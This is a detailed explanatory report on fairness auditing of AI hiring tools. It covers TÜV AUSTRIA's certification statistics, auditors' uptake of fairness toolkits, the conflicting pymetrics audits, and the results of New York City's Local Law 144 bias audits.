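TÜV AUSTRIA's method begins with a written definition of the system's intended use, the technical requirements for its inputs, and how to draw a random sample of cases. For a résumé tool, it might specify applicants for warehouse jobs in Austria, the accepted file formats, and a random draw from one year's applications. Another tester could then repeat the evaluation. Schweighofer and colleagues don't settle whether the client or the auditor draws the sample, and a client who wants a good result could bias the draw.

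The sampling method can change what an accuracy figure means. Schweighofer and colleagues imagine a system that inspects metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a simple random sample, it could reach 80% accuracy by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contained equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy overall would require the system to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly. The same arithmetic applies to a hiring tool when 20% of the applicants belong to a minority.

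The test cases must also be new to the model. In a study of chest X-rays, researchers split 112,120 images from 30,805 patients at random, so some patients appeared in both the training and the validation data. Performance fell when the researchers kept each patient's images in only one set. Hiring data has the same problem if one person applies for several jobs.

The client then sets a minimum performance, and the model has to beat it by more than chance would explain. In Schweighofer and colleagues' example, the minimum accuracy is 0.90. The test calculates the probability that a model with a true accuracy of exactly 0.90 would do at least as well as the model being tested. If that probability is below 5%, the model passes.

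| Test cases | Correct | Accuracy | Chance of doing this well with a true accuracy of 0.90 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.94 | 11.7% | Fail |
| 200 | 188 | 0.94 | 3.2% | Pass |

With 100 cases, the model would need 96 correct answers. The rule is much harder to meet for small groups. If the minimum of 0.90 applied to each group separately, and 40 of the 200 cases came from Black applicants, the model would have to judge all 40 correctly. This is because a model with a true accuracy of 0.90 would make at most one error about 8% of the time, which is too often under the rule.

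This puts the burden of proof on the company, which most toolkit checks don't do. In the German Credit demonstration, the gender difference passed because it was within the limit of 0.10, even though its margin of error was probably about 0.12. A certifier who applied TÜV AUSTRIA's logic to that limit would reject the result. The accuracy of 0.795 would still meet its minimum of 0.70.

Schweighofer and colleagues require the client to choose a fairness measure and a limit in advance, justify any method it used to shrink the gap between groups, and document the findings. The limit is still a matter of judgement, and they don't work through an example of such a test. They use explanations to look for faults, such as a model relying on a watermark in an image, but they think no current method can confirm that a model relies on the right features.

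A certificate that requires a model to meet several requirements on the same data does not need the stricter test that some want. A model that falls short on one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing that one, and so of being certified, however many others there are. Repeated attempts are a problem, because one lucky pass is enough. If a company submits ten versions that all fall just short, each with a 5% chance of passing on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

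Retraining creates the same problem, since a test result holds only for the version the auditor tested. Schweighofer and colleagues suggest dividing the 5% among future versions in advance. If a vendor planned 12 monthly versions with equal shares, the first would need 191 correct answers out of 200 instead of 188. A version's share carries over to the next one only if that version passes. The vendor would also need new test data every month, which may cost more than the calculations.

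The AI Act is more lenient about updates. A substantial change to a system normally requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial. A vendor's first monthly update could therefore invalidate TÜV AUSTRIA's test result but leave the vendor's own declaration under the Act valid.

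## Do auditors use these toolkits?

Forster and colleagues built the CertX scheme around five existing toolkits, but auditors more often write their own code or adapt software made for other purposes. The best evidence on this dates from 2022 and 2023, so it is a better guide to why auditors don't use toolkits than to how many use them today.

### What the 62% figure measures

Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360 and 7% used a standard framework for the whole audit. The original survey, in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), supports a weaker claim because 96 of the 152 respondents had never taken part in an audit of an AI system. Other questions put to the auditors got 43 to 46 answers, so the 7% is probably about three people.

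The 62% figure is also indirect. When asked about particular pre-built tools, 38% of survey respondents said they used none, and Ojewale and colleagues evidently counted everyone else as a user. Someone who tried AI Fairness 360 once would count the same as someone who runs it in every audit. Costanza-Chock and colleagues themselves conclude that most practitioners rely on custom-built frameworks and tools. Both findings can be true, since an auditor can use Fairlearn for one table and write the rest of the code from scratch.

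Over three quarters of these auditors assessed accuracy, fairness and statistical soundness, while only about half checked whether people could report harm or appeal a decision. Of the 43 surveyed auditors who were asked for a link to their audit process, only seven linked to any documentation and only four to results. Several said client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more.

### What the 390 tools are for

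Ojewale and colleagues looked at the supply of tools as well as their use. By August 2022 they had 148 tools from academic papers, news articles, government reports and similar sources. Keyword searches and links added 181 by October 2022, and they found another 61 by September 2023. They sorted the tools by the stage of an audit that each one supports:

| Stage | What the tools help an auditor do | Tools |
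|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | Find systems worth auditing and the harm they may do | 43 |
| Standards | Set principles, fill in checklists, document systems, track regulation | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Use data or models through access that the owner controls | 12 |
| Data collection | Gather evidence without the owner's help, for instance by copying web pages automatically | 42 |
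| Performance analysis | Measure and explain what a model does | 116 |
| Advocacy | Campaign for changes after an audit | 13 |
| Audit communication | Present results to a wider audience | 2 |

The summary table gives slightly higher counts, such as 194 for standards and 126 for performance analysis. Both sets of counts add up to more than 390, presumably because some tools serve several stages.

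"Tool" has a broad meaning here. The standards group includes 75 statements of principle and 41 checklists, and only 8% of its entries contain code or data. Of the 390 tools, 27 evaluate fairness, and these are the options for an auditor who wants to compare error rates between groups.

The catalogue can't show how often auditors use each tool, but it includes statistics from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Programmers had made 10,140 copies ("forks") of Scrapy, which collects web pages, compared with 715 of AI Fairness 360 and 360 of Fairlearn. Most people who copy Scrapy are not auditing anything, so the comparison is weak evidence about audits. Still, several auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they spent far more effort getting and cleaning data than calculating measures from it.

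### Why auditors build their own

Ojewale and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations, including technology companies, newsrooms, universities and government agencies. They recruited partly through their own contacts, mostly in North America, and few interviewees worked for the law and consulting firms that sell audits. The interviews are good evidence of practitioners' reasons, but not of how common each reason is.

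Some interviewees found that existing tools didn't suit their work. A government auditor expected them to only complicate the work. Another interviewee needed to process data on millions of users, which is different from running an open-source function on a table. Journalists usually had to write a new program for each website they studied, then keep repairing it as the site changed.

Others doubted the methods, including an auditor at a start-up who was not convinced that some popular monitoring and validation methods were valid. SHAP, the most popular performance tool in the catalogue, estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Ojewale and colleagues cite research finding that its estimates are easy to misuse, though governments recommend the tool in official guidance.

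One internal auditor gave a more political reason. Colleagues who disliked a result couldn't take the algorithm elsewhere for a better one, because the auditor's team had built the testing infrastructure. This gives an auditor more power within the company, but the results are weaker evidence for outsiders, who can't repeat the tests.

### What auditors lacked

Auditors complained most often about getting data. Outside auditors often depend on an API that the audited company controls, and the company can raise its price or close it, as Twitter and Reddit did. Companies also tend to ask what an auditor intends to test before granting access, which gives them time to prepare. Collecting data without permission is legally risky. In 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated.

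Auditors with data still had to understand it. One government auditor put 90% of the work into finding out what the tables and columns meant and which tables could sensibly be joined. Ojewale and colleagues found no tool designed for this work. The German Credit audit went wrong over the meaning of a single code, a mistake no fairness function could have caught.

Interviewees also wanted shared standards. They found many statements of principle too vague to apply and many checklists too narrowly focused on fairness. Even when they knew which law applied, they often didn't know which measure would satisfy it. This is more a problem for regulators than for programmers, since Fairlearn can compute whatever measure the regulator picks.

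Auditors also could not always protect the integrity of their work or make anyone act on it. Interviewees described audited companies blocking publication or restricting the scope of an audit. Companies can also ignore an audit's findings, whatever tool produced them. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 28 of 43 auditors lacked a commitment from the audited company to fix problems within a set time, and 80% had recommended changes that nobody made.

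### Is access the real obstacle?

Low uptake may therefore reflect auditors' poor access to data and systems more than flaws in the tools. Fairlearn's central function needs three columns of data, and an outsider auditing a hiring tool may have none of them. The survey gives this explanation some support. No internal auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of independent outsiders. The groups were very small, with at most 16 people in each.

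Lack of access to data can't be the whole explanation, because some internal auditors have the data and still build their own tools. They also have little to gain from a library for the simplest measures, since an impact ratio takes only three divisions in a spreadsheet. Libraries save more time on confidence intervals, comparisons across dozens of overlapping groups, and model explanations, where home-made code is also more likely to contain a mistake. Better access would probably increase the number of audits more than the share of auditors who use a toolkit.

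### What developers did when they had the data

Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, removed the access problem by giving participants a dataset on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. Participants had to build a model to help teachers decide who should get extra tutoring, and then examine its fairness. All had met fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Eleven completed the study. They thought aloud while exploring Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for about half an hour and then trying to use one of them.

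Many participants changed the problem to suit the software. Seven had planned to predict a number, but five of these switched to predicting a class when they saw that the toolkits supported classes better. Someone must then choose the cut-off between pupils who get tutoring and pupils who don't. Only two participants objected that a toolkit's functions shouldn't determine the type of model.

Nine participants assumed that sex was a sensitive feature. Seven of the nine tried to make the model fair just by removing or ignoring such features, and none of the seven asked whether other columns might act as substitutes. Most participants copied their code from the tutorials. Only one tried to reason through the implications of the choice of measure or sensitive feature.

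These developers were using the toolkits for the first time and under time pressure, so an experienced auditor should do much better. But their habits matter to auditors who review a company's own tests. Those auditors should ask why the company chose each measure, and be suspicious if it did so because the tutorial used it.

Deng and colleagues also ran a survey, which suggests time pressure is normal at work. Of 24 respondents, 14 would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for fairness. Of 39 people who gave reasons for exploring a toolkit, 32 wanted to learn fairness concepts and terms, so many were using the documentation to learn the subject. Only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it, and those who did probably cared about the subject more than most.

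The study is four years old. A developer today might ask an AI assistant for the code instead of copying it from a tutorial. This would prevent many of the syntax errors, but the developer could accept the assistant's choice of measure just as uncritically.

Later research has added little about uptake. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) reports that most evaluations of these tools focus on usability and neglect whether the tools change how people develop AI. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, a 2025 workshop presentation, repeats the criticism that audit tools concentrate on evaluation. It draws on more than 400 tools, but its interviews with 35 practitioners are apparently the same ones that Ojewale and colleagues conducted, so it doesn't provide a new estimate of how many auditors use toolkits.

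### Will the code still run in ten years?

An auditor who does choose a toolkit may still need it after its developers have lost interest in it. Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the technical documentation for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market. An inspector in 2038 could therefore ask someone to repeat a fairness test from 2028.

FAT Forensics, a library by Sokol and colleagues, shows how quickly updates to a library can stop, even though its developers wanted to avoid abandoned "paperware". Its public record lists five releases: two in late 2019, one in May 2020, and two in 2022, the last in September. The last code upload was in June 2023. Four people made all 45 recorded changes to the main version, and Sokol made 29 of them.

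The library came with documentation and automatic tests and received updates for three years, so it is better than paperware. But it never attracted many users. In one month of 2025, people or automated systems downloaded it 56 times from Python's main package site. Users and developers had opened only five issues (bug reports and requests) on GitHub, one of which came from outside the project. With so few users, the lack of bug reports more likely means that few people have looked at the code than that the code is excellent.

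The larger toolkits depend less on one person. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that supports open-source software, hosts AI Fairness 360, and Fairlearn is now a community project. Programmers had made 514 copies of AI Fairness 360 and 280 of Fairlearn when Deng and colleagues wrote their paper, and 715 and 360 respectively by the time of a later count by Ojewale and colleagues. With more users, someone is more likely to notice an error, but the number of copies measures popularity, not whether anyone fixes the errors. An auditor should check the dates of recent releases and how quickly the maintainers answer bug reports.

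Even an active project can drop a feature that an auditor relied on. Fairlearn has dropped the dashboard that several participants in Deng and colleagues' study had particularly liked because it made results easier to explain to managers. One interviewee in Ojewale and colleagues' study suggested putting expiry dates on tools.

When old code no longer installs or stops with an error, everyone can see the problem. It is more dangerous when the code still runs but returns a different answer. FAT Forensics, for example, accepts scikit-learn version 0.19.2 "or later" for its optional functions, so someone who installs the library years after an audit may get a much newer scikit-learn than the auditor had. If a default setting has changed in the meantime, the same script could fit a different surrogate model and give a rejected applicant a different explanation. A second auditor would then have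 to work out whether the first made a mistake, the vendor changed the model, or the supporting software changed.

Abandoned code has the advantage of staying the same. If the auditor saves the library together with the exact version of every package it uses, a later auditor has a good chance of reproducing the result. The simplest findings can be checked without the library. For example, anyone can recalculate the impact ratio by hand if the audit file records the size of each group and how many of its members the tool recommended.

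## What happened when a hiring vendor's own fairness tests were audited?

The hiring-software company pymetrics wrote and published its own fairness toolkit, which it used to test models before employers relied on them. It also let two teams of outside researchers examine its work. The first studied the code in 2020 and passed it. The second analysed four years of recommendations about real applicants and reported in May 2026 that, in about one in ten of the jobs with enough data, pymetrics had recommended Black applicants at a much lower rate than the group it recommended most often. Both results can be right, because the toolkit tested the models on different people from the applicants they later assessed.

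### Games, and a model for each job

Pymetrics started in 2013. Applicants play a core set of 12 online games, from which the company infers traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each job, it builds a separate model that predicts which applicants resemble the employer's good performers. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe the steps:

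1. Between 50 and 100 of the employer's good performers in that job play the games.
2. A data scientist at pymetrics draws a comparison group from past players, to stand in for likely applicants.
3. The software trains a model to tell the employees from the comparison group. In the code that the researchers saw, it could use 64 features of how people played.
4. The data scientist tests the model on a third set of people, the "bias group". This usually contains over 10,000 past players who reported their sex and race, with equal numbers from each group.
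5. If the lowest pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest, the software searches for another combination of features. If it finds none that is both fair and accurate enough, pymetrics doesn't release a model.

By default, applicants who score below the 50th percentile are "Not Recommended" and those at or above the 70th are "Highly Recommended", though employers can ask for different cut-offs. A model has to pass the fairness test at both cut-offs.

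The bias group contains no applicants for the job in question, which lets pymetrics test the model before anyone's application depends on it. But a model for a trading job at a London bank could pass the fairness test on 10,000 past players from many countries and occupations and still fail it on the bank's applicants.

### What audit-AI could check

The company's toolkit, audit-AI, does the arithmetic in step 4. Pymetrics built it to check its clients' models, according to VentureBeat, and then released it as open source. A programmer supplies a group label and a score for each person. The main function compares the groups' pass rates at a cut-off, applies the four-fifths rule and several significance tests, and prints whether the model passes.

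In the sample code in the documentation for pymetrics' *audit-AI*, the function for comparing groups has no input for the job. If a programmer passes in a table of applicants for 100 jobs, it compares the groups across all 100 at once. The library also offers the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares groups within each region or time period and combines the comparisons into one result. An auditor could use this test with jobs in place of regions, but a gap against Black applicants in one job and a gap in their favour in another would partly cancel out, and the result wouldn't identify either job.

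Anyone can inspect audit-AI, but pymetrics kept the rest of its production code private. Outsiders could check how the company calculated a ratio, but only someone with access to the private code could check how it prepared the data, chose the bias group, or searched for a model that passed.

### The audit of 2020

In the summer of 2020, four computer scientists at Northeastern University in Boston received internal manuals and eight "notebooks" from pymetrics. Notebooks are the files in which the company's data scientists build models. The full report is *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues. One notebook was a blank template and seven came from completed projects. Only one of those seven included its data. Pymetrics chose five of the seven at random from the previous six months. The sample was small, since the company had more than 600 active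 projects that year.

The researchers set five questions:

| Question | What they did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use sex or race as an input? | Read the code | No, only the test uses them |
| Could an employer trick the software into approving a biased model? | Fed it rigged data about employees | They couldn't get one past the test |
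| Could staff release a biased model by mistake or on purpose? | Reviewed the release procedure | Unlikely, because two people must check each model |
| Does the way pymetrics prepares data distort the test? | Compared seven ways of filling in missing values | Not enough to matter |

The answer to the fourth question depends on people, because the software doesn't stop a data scientist from uploading an untested model and the production system doesn't repeat the test. Instead, the data scientist fills in a checklist of over 100 questions and a colleague reviews it. The researchers thought this offered reasonable protection but didn't report how often the reviews had caught a mistake.

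The researchers did the most statistical work on the fifth question. When a player skips part of a game, the software fills the gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than other groups, and the median was the least accurate of the seven methods for filling them. But when the researchers used other methods, the ratio for the one model they tested hardly changed. That model passed at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile, so the result doesn't cover an employer who considers only the top 10%.

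Wilson and colleagues concluded that they were "comfortable stating that pymetrics passed the audit", subject to the audit's limits. They also wrote that the company's process produces models that conform to the four-fifths rule. A client could easily take this to mean that real applicants from different groups would pass at similar rates, but the researchers hadn't measured those rates.

### Who paid, and what they agreed to leave out

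Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to Northeastern University and paid it in full before the researchers delivered their findings. The university has posted the contract, the budget and an agreement in which the lead auditor promised not to work for a competitor on its *Algorithm Audits* page. Pymetrics didn't know in advance which tests the researchers would run. It had 30 days to fix any problem privately before they discussed it in public, but it couldn't stop them from publishing. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the 2021 paper, which states that they didn't write or alter the audit's methods or results. The Northeastern team wrote the full report alone.

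These are good safeguards against a company that wants to suppress bad news, but they do less about the audit's scope, which the researchers and pymetrics agreed on beforehand. The researchers would not question the use of the four-fifths rule or look at combinations of groups, such as Black women. They also left out any test that pymetrics had customised for a client, and whether the games predict job performance, which they felt unqualified to judge.

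The most important exclusion from the audit was "back-testing", in which pymetrics re-tests a model on the people who actually applied. Wilson and colleagues worried that the bias group might not resemble real applicants. They were partly reassured because pymetrics said that it back-tests its models and replaces any that fail, but they didn't verify this.

### Pooled results that pass

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Pymetrics gave Bommasani, Bana and colleagues records of about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto the research.

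Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. A pooled analysis published by pymetrics researchers in 2023 also found no gap that would prompt legal scrutiny.

Pooling can hide large gaps, though, as this invented example with two jobs shows:

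| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Black rate divided by White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 540 of 900 (60%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.67 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 220 of 400 (55%) | 1.10 |
| Both jobs | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 0.88 |

The model for job 1 clearly fails the four-fifths rule. But four in five Black applicants apply for job 2, where they do slightly better than White applicants. The vendor therefore passes with a pooled ratio of 0.88, although this doesn't help the 60 Black applicants whom the model for job 1 rejected.

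Pooling jobs can also make a vendor look worse than it is. Suppose the model for job 1 passes 60% of every group and the model for job 2 passes 30%. With the same applicants as before, the pooled rates would be 57% for White applicants and 36% for Black applicants. The ratio would be 0.63, even though neither model treats the groups differently. Vendors therefore have as much reason as critics to want separate results for each job.

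Pymetrics knew that a system can look unbiased for a whole population and still be biased in smaller groups within it. A pymetrics paper, *Designing Artificial Intelligence With Ethical Principles at the Forefront* (2023), warns of this, and the internal manual that Wilson and colleagues quote tells staff to calculate the ratios separately for each position and location.

### The same data, position by position

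Bommasani and colleagues argue that relying on a pooled figure is an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of US guidelines, which assess discrimination job by job. They therefore tested each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant on a z-test.

They had enough data to test 772 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants, and 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. Running 772 tests would probably produce some false alarms, so they applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to at most 5%. That left 82 positions (10.6%), of which about four might be false alarms.

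The 82 flagged positions were popular, receiving 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications by people who reported that they were Black. If pymetrics had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most successful group in each position, another 11,513 of the applications would have succeeded. The average gap in these positions was therefore about 29 percentage points, far more than the six-point gap in the pooled figures.

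Results for Black applicants also varied by occupation:

| Occupation group | Overall ratio | Positions tested | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 5 |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 8 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 2 |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 2 |
| All positions, including those not listed here | 0.84 | 772 | 82 |

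The overall ratio is 0.84 here, not 0.90, because it averages the results of separate positions. Only architecture and engineering falls below 0.8, based on just eight positions. Someone who examined computing jobs as a group would have passed them at 0.81 and missed the eight flagged positions.

Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of the positions tested for them, and 14.74% of their applications went to those positions. There was little adverse impact by sex alone. But 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, a combined group that the Northeastern auditors had agreed to leave out. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because each combined group is measured against the highest rate among a larger number of groups.

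### How far these numbers go

Only 40.2% of applicants reported their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected applicants and positions. They are probably right, since 974 positions had too little data to test for Black applicants. But the true ratio for a position could be higher or lower than the measured one if Black applicants who didn't report their race did better or worse than those who did.

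Pymetrics had told the Northeastern team that over 75% of players complete its survey on sex and race. The two figures may be compatible, because employers decide whether pymetrics can ask, and the higher figure may cover only people who saw the survey. An auditor should find out whether a reported response rate covers all players or only those who saw the survey.

The four-fifths rule is also American, but the data is global. About 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. US law may therefore not cover some of the flagged positions. Even for American jobs, an employer can defend a model that predicts job performance, and the researchers had no data on how well these models predicted it.

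The auditors didn't know what employers did with the recommendations, so they assumed that anyone pymetrics didn't recommend was very likely to be rejected. This is plausible for positions with an average of 2,404 applications, but some employers used other cut-offs or more than two categories.

Other researchers can't easily check the analysis. The agreement with pymetrics barred the team from sharing the data, gave them access only until the end of 2025, and required them to delete their copy within a day of that date. Recalculating the figure of 82 would require a new agreement with pymetrics.

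### Rejected everywhere

The same data showed that someone who plays Pymetrics's games badly on one afternoon could lose their chance at several companies. Pymetrics keeps an applicant's game results for up to 330 days and reuses them for other applications, and different employers share 42 of its models. Comparing groups within a single job could not detect this problem.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four. Pymetrics rejected about 42% of applications on average, so if the four decisions had been independent, only about 3% of these people would have been rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison using each position's rejection rate, and also found that more people were rejected everywhere they applied than chance would explain. In an earlier experiment that sent fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies, applicants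 were rejected everywhere they applied about as often as expected by chance.

Some of this pattern may be legitimate, because a weak candidate should do badly everywhere. The researchers couldn't measure how good the applicants were. They asked pymetrics to run 495 models on a random sample of applicants, and got results for 939 people. Each would have passed at least 52 models. But to get the risk of being rejected by every employer below 0.1%, a person would have had to apply to about 25 jobs similar to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

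### Did the auditors miss it?

The two studies conflict much less than their headlines suggest:

| | Northeastern audit | Bommasani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the code carry out the company's test before release? | Did real applicants pass at similar rates? |
| People | Past players in the bias group | Applicants who reported their race |
| Coverage | Seven completed projects, one with data | 772 positions for Black applicants |
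| Period | Summer 2020 | December 2018 to December 2022 |
| Result | Pass | Adverse impact in 82 positions |

A model can pass the first test and fail the second for several reasons. The applicants may differ from the bias group, the client may have asked for a customised test, or pymetrics may have changed its process after the audit. Chance is a poor explanation, because the flagged positions averaged almost 500 applications from Black applicants and a 29-point gap. The difference between applicants and the bias group seems the most likely cause, and is the one that worried the Northeastern team.

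Running the 82 flagged models on their original bias groups would show why they were flagged. If the models passed, the bias groups were a poor guide to real applicants, and if they failed, pymetrics had not followed its own procedure. Neither team had both the models and the bias groups.

Back-testing should have exposed many of these gaps, since the manual required a separate test for each position, and in some cases it may have. Bommasani and colleagues don't report which of the flagged models pymetrics had already replaced, so their results don't prove that the back-testing failed. However, the Northeastern audit doesn't provide evidence that it worked.

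The auditors answered the questions they had set and clearly listed what they excluded. If they made a mistake, it was agreeing to a scope that left out back-testing, the part of the process that mattered most to applicants. An employer who read only that pymetrics had "passed" would have learned very little about its own vacancies.

### What the vendor said

Pymetrics no longer operates independently. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that the assessment company Harver acquired it in 2022 and did not respond to a request for comment on the 2026 study. Lichtenberg points out that the study's criticism is of the company's decision to pool the data, not its arithmetic. The research agreement entitled the vendor to have any repairs it made described in the paper, but the paper describes none.

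Harver does publish newer figures. BABL AI, the firm of Lam and colleagues, audited the product in July 2025 for New York City's law, using 2024 data. The summary for applicants, pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, reports that Black applicants had the highest selection rate among the racial groups large enough to compare (59.0%, against 57.1% for White applicants). The summary calls the company's tools "fair and unbiased", but BABL AI states in the attached report that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

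The pooled rate for Black applicants was higher in 2024 than in the earlier data, which may reflect better models or a different mix of jobs. Harver did the testing itself, and BABL AI reviewed it. The published results again combine all positions, as New York's rules appear to allow, so applicants can't use them to tell whether the gaps in individual jobs have closed.

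## What did New York's compulsory bias audits produce?

Harver published its summary for pymetrics applicants because of Local Law 144, which has required yearly "bias audits" of automated hiring tools in New York City since July 2023. No government had previously made companies commission independent audits of commercial algorithms and publish the results. Researchers had found 116 of these audits by November 2024. The audits are a rare public record of fairness measurements on hiring tools in use, but most reveal little about how a particular employer's tool treats that employer's applicants.

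### Who needs an audit

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using such a tool for hiring or promotion unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law makes the employer responsible, although a vendor usually owns the model and often holds the data.

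The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), the city agency that enforces the law, narrowed the law's scope when it wrote the detailed rules. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Wright, Muenster and colleagues point out in *Null Compliance* that two employers with the same model can therefore have different duties. An employer that gives a résumé tool's score 60% of the weight and an interview 40% needs an audit, but one that reverses those weights doesn't. Nobody outside the company can check which weights it really uses.

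### Two calculations and no pass mark

The auditor reports each group's selection rate if the tool decides who advances, or its "scoring rate" if the tool gives scores. The scoring rate is the share of the group that scores above the whole sample's median. The auditor then uses these rates to calculate impact ratios for two sexes, seven racial and ethnic categories, and their 14 combinations, such as Black women. The law doesn't cover age or disability.

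The size of a gap depends on the cut-off, and the median is a lenient one because half of applicants pass it. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply. Their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower. With a cut-off at the median, the impact ratio for women is 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10% of applicants, the ratio falls to 0.70.

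An auditor may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues read, auditors had omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. Rates for tiny groups are unreliable, so some exclusion makes sense, but a percentage is the wrong test. An auditor may ignore a group of 1,900 in a dataset of 100,000 applicants, which is plenty for a good estimate, but must report on a group of four in a dataset of 200.

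The auditor should normally use "historical data", which comes from real use of the tool and can combine several employers and jobs. If there is too little of it for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data", which the rules define as any other data.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.30 complies by publishing that number and can keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

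### What the 116 audits reported

*Auditing the Audits* (2025), by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, is the most complete study of the results. The researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months looking for audits, because the city keeps no central collection. They found 44 reports by 11 auditors, posted by 31 employers and vendors. They count each combination of tool, job, employer, auditor and year as a separate audit, for a total of 116. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which argues for stricter audits, but the team has published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

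| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| No identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% of audits |
| No identifiable job or position | 62% of audits |
| Historical data | 75% of reports |
| Test data | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |

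Most of the audits apparently broke the law's requirement to give the date of first use. The law doesn't require the job title, but without it a reader can't tell which applicants a ratio describes.

The 53% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a full audit contains 23 groups and one low ratio is enough to count. In the smaller collection that Wright and colleagues read, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. If each of 23 ratios independently had the same chance of being low, about 40% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios also come from groups so small that a few different decisions would change the ratio.

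Gerchick and colleagues counted the tables for sex, race and their combinations as separate results and found that 23% included a ratio below 0.8. None of the tables for sex alone did. In 41% of the results with a ratio that low, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

### Ratios that should be impossible

A ratio above 1 can't occur if the auditor follows the definition, because no group's rate can exceed the highest one. When a ratio does exceed 1, the auditor has used a comparison group that wasn't the most selected, which usually makes the tool look fairer. Suppose the selection rates are 0.60 for Asian applicants, 0.50 for White applicants and 0.42 for Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.70 when measured against Asian applicants, as the law requires, but 0.84 when measured against White applicants. If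 all the ratios in a table use White applicants as the comparison group, the ratio for Asian applicants will be 1.20, and a reader can correct the others by dividing them by 1.20.

Most auditors don't make this mistake, despite the 54% figure. Gerchick and colleagues trace almost all of the audits with this mistake to one firm, DCI Consulting Group, and its work on tools from the vendor HireVue. DCI produced only 20% of the reports, but some of its reports cover many tools and jobs. Because of how DCI combined data, it sometimes compared groups with one that wasn't the most selected.

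In the one other case, the auditor apparently ignored groups below 2% of the data when choosing the comparison group, which is defensible. Otherwise, a group of three people who all happened to advance would set the highest selection rate at 100%, and a group with a rate of 50% would get an impact ratio of 0.50.

Gerchick and colleagues also found tables in which the selection rate didn't equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. Rounding could explain some of these cases but not all. Any toolkit would do that division correctly, so auditors could have avoided at least this error by generating their tables from code.

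### Whose applicants were they?

Some of the 16% of reports based on test data measured nothing about the tool, because the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function in Python. Random scores are unrelated to the applicant, so about half the people in any large group will score above the median. All the impact ratios will then be close to 1, even if the real tool rejects every woman. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

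An employer that relies on pooled historical data is supposed to contribute its own, but Gerchick and colleagues warn that its share can be very small or even zero. They found identical results in reports posted by different companies. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had all used HireVue tools, and their reports probably shared some underlying analyses. The rules allow this, but a reader of Pfizer's report can't tell how many of the people in it applied to Pfizer. Pooled figures can also hide large gaps in single jobs, as they did in the pymetrics data.

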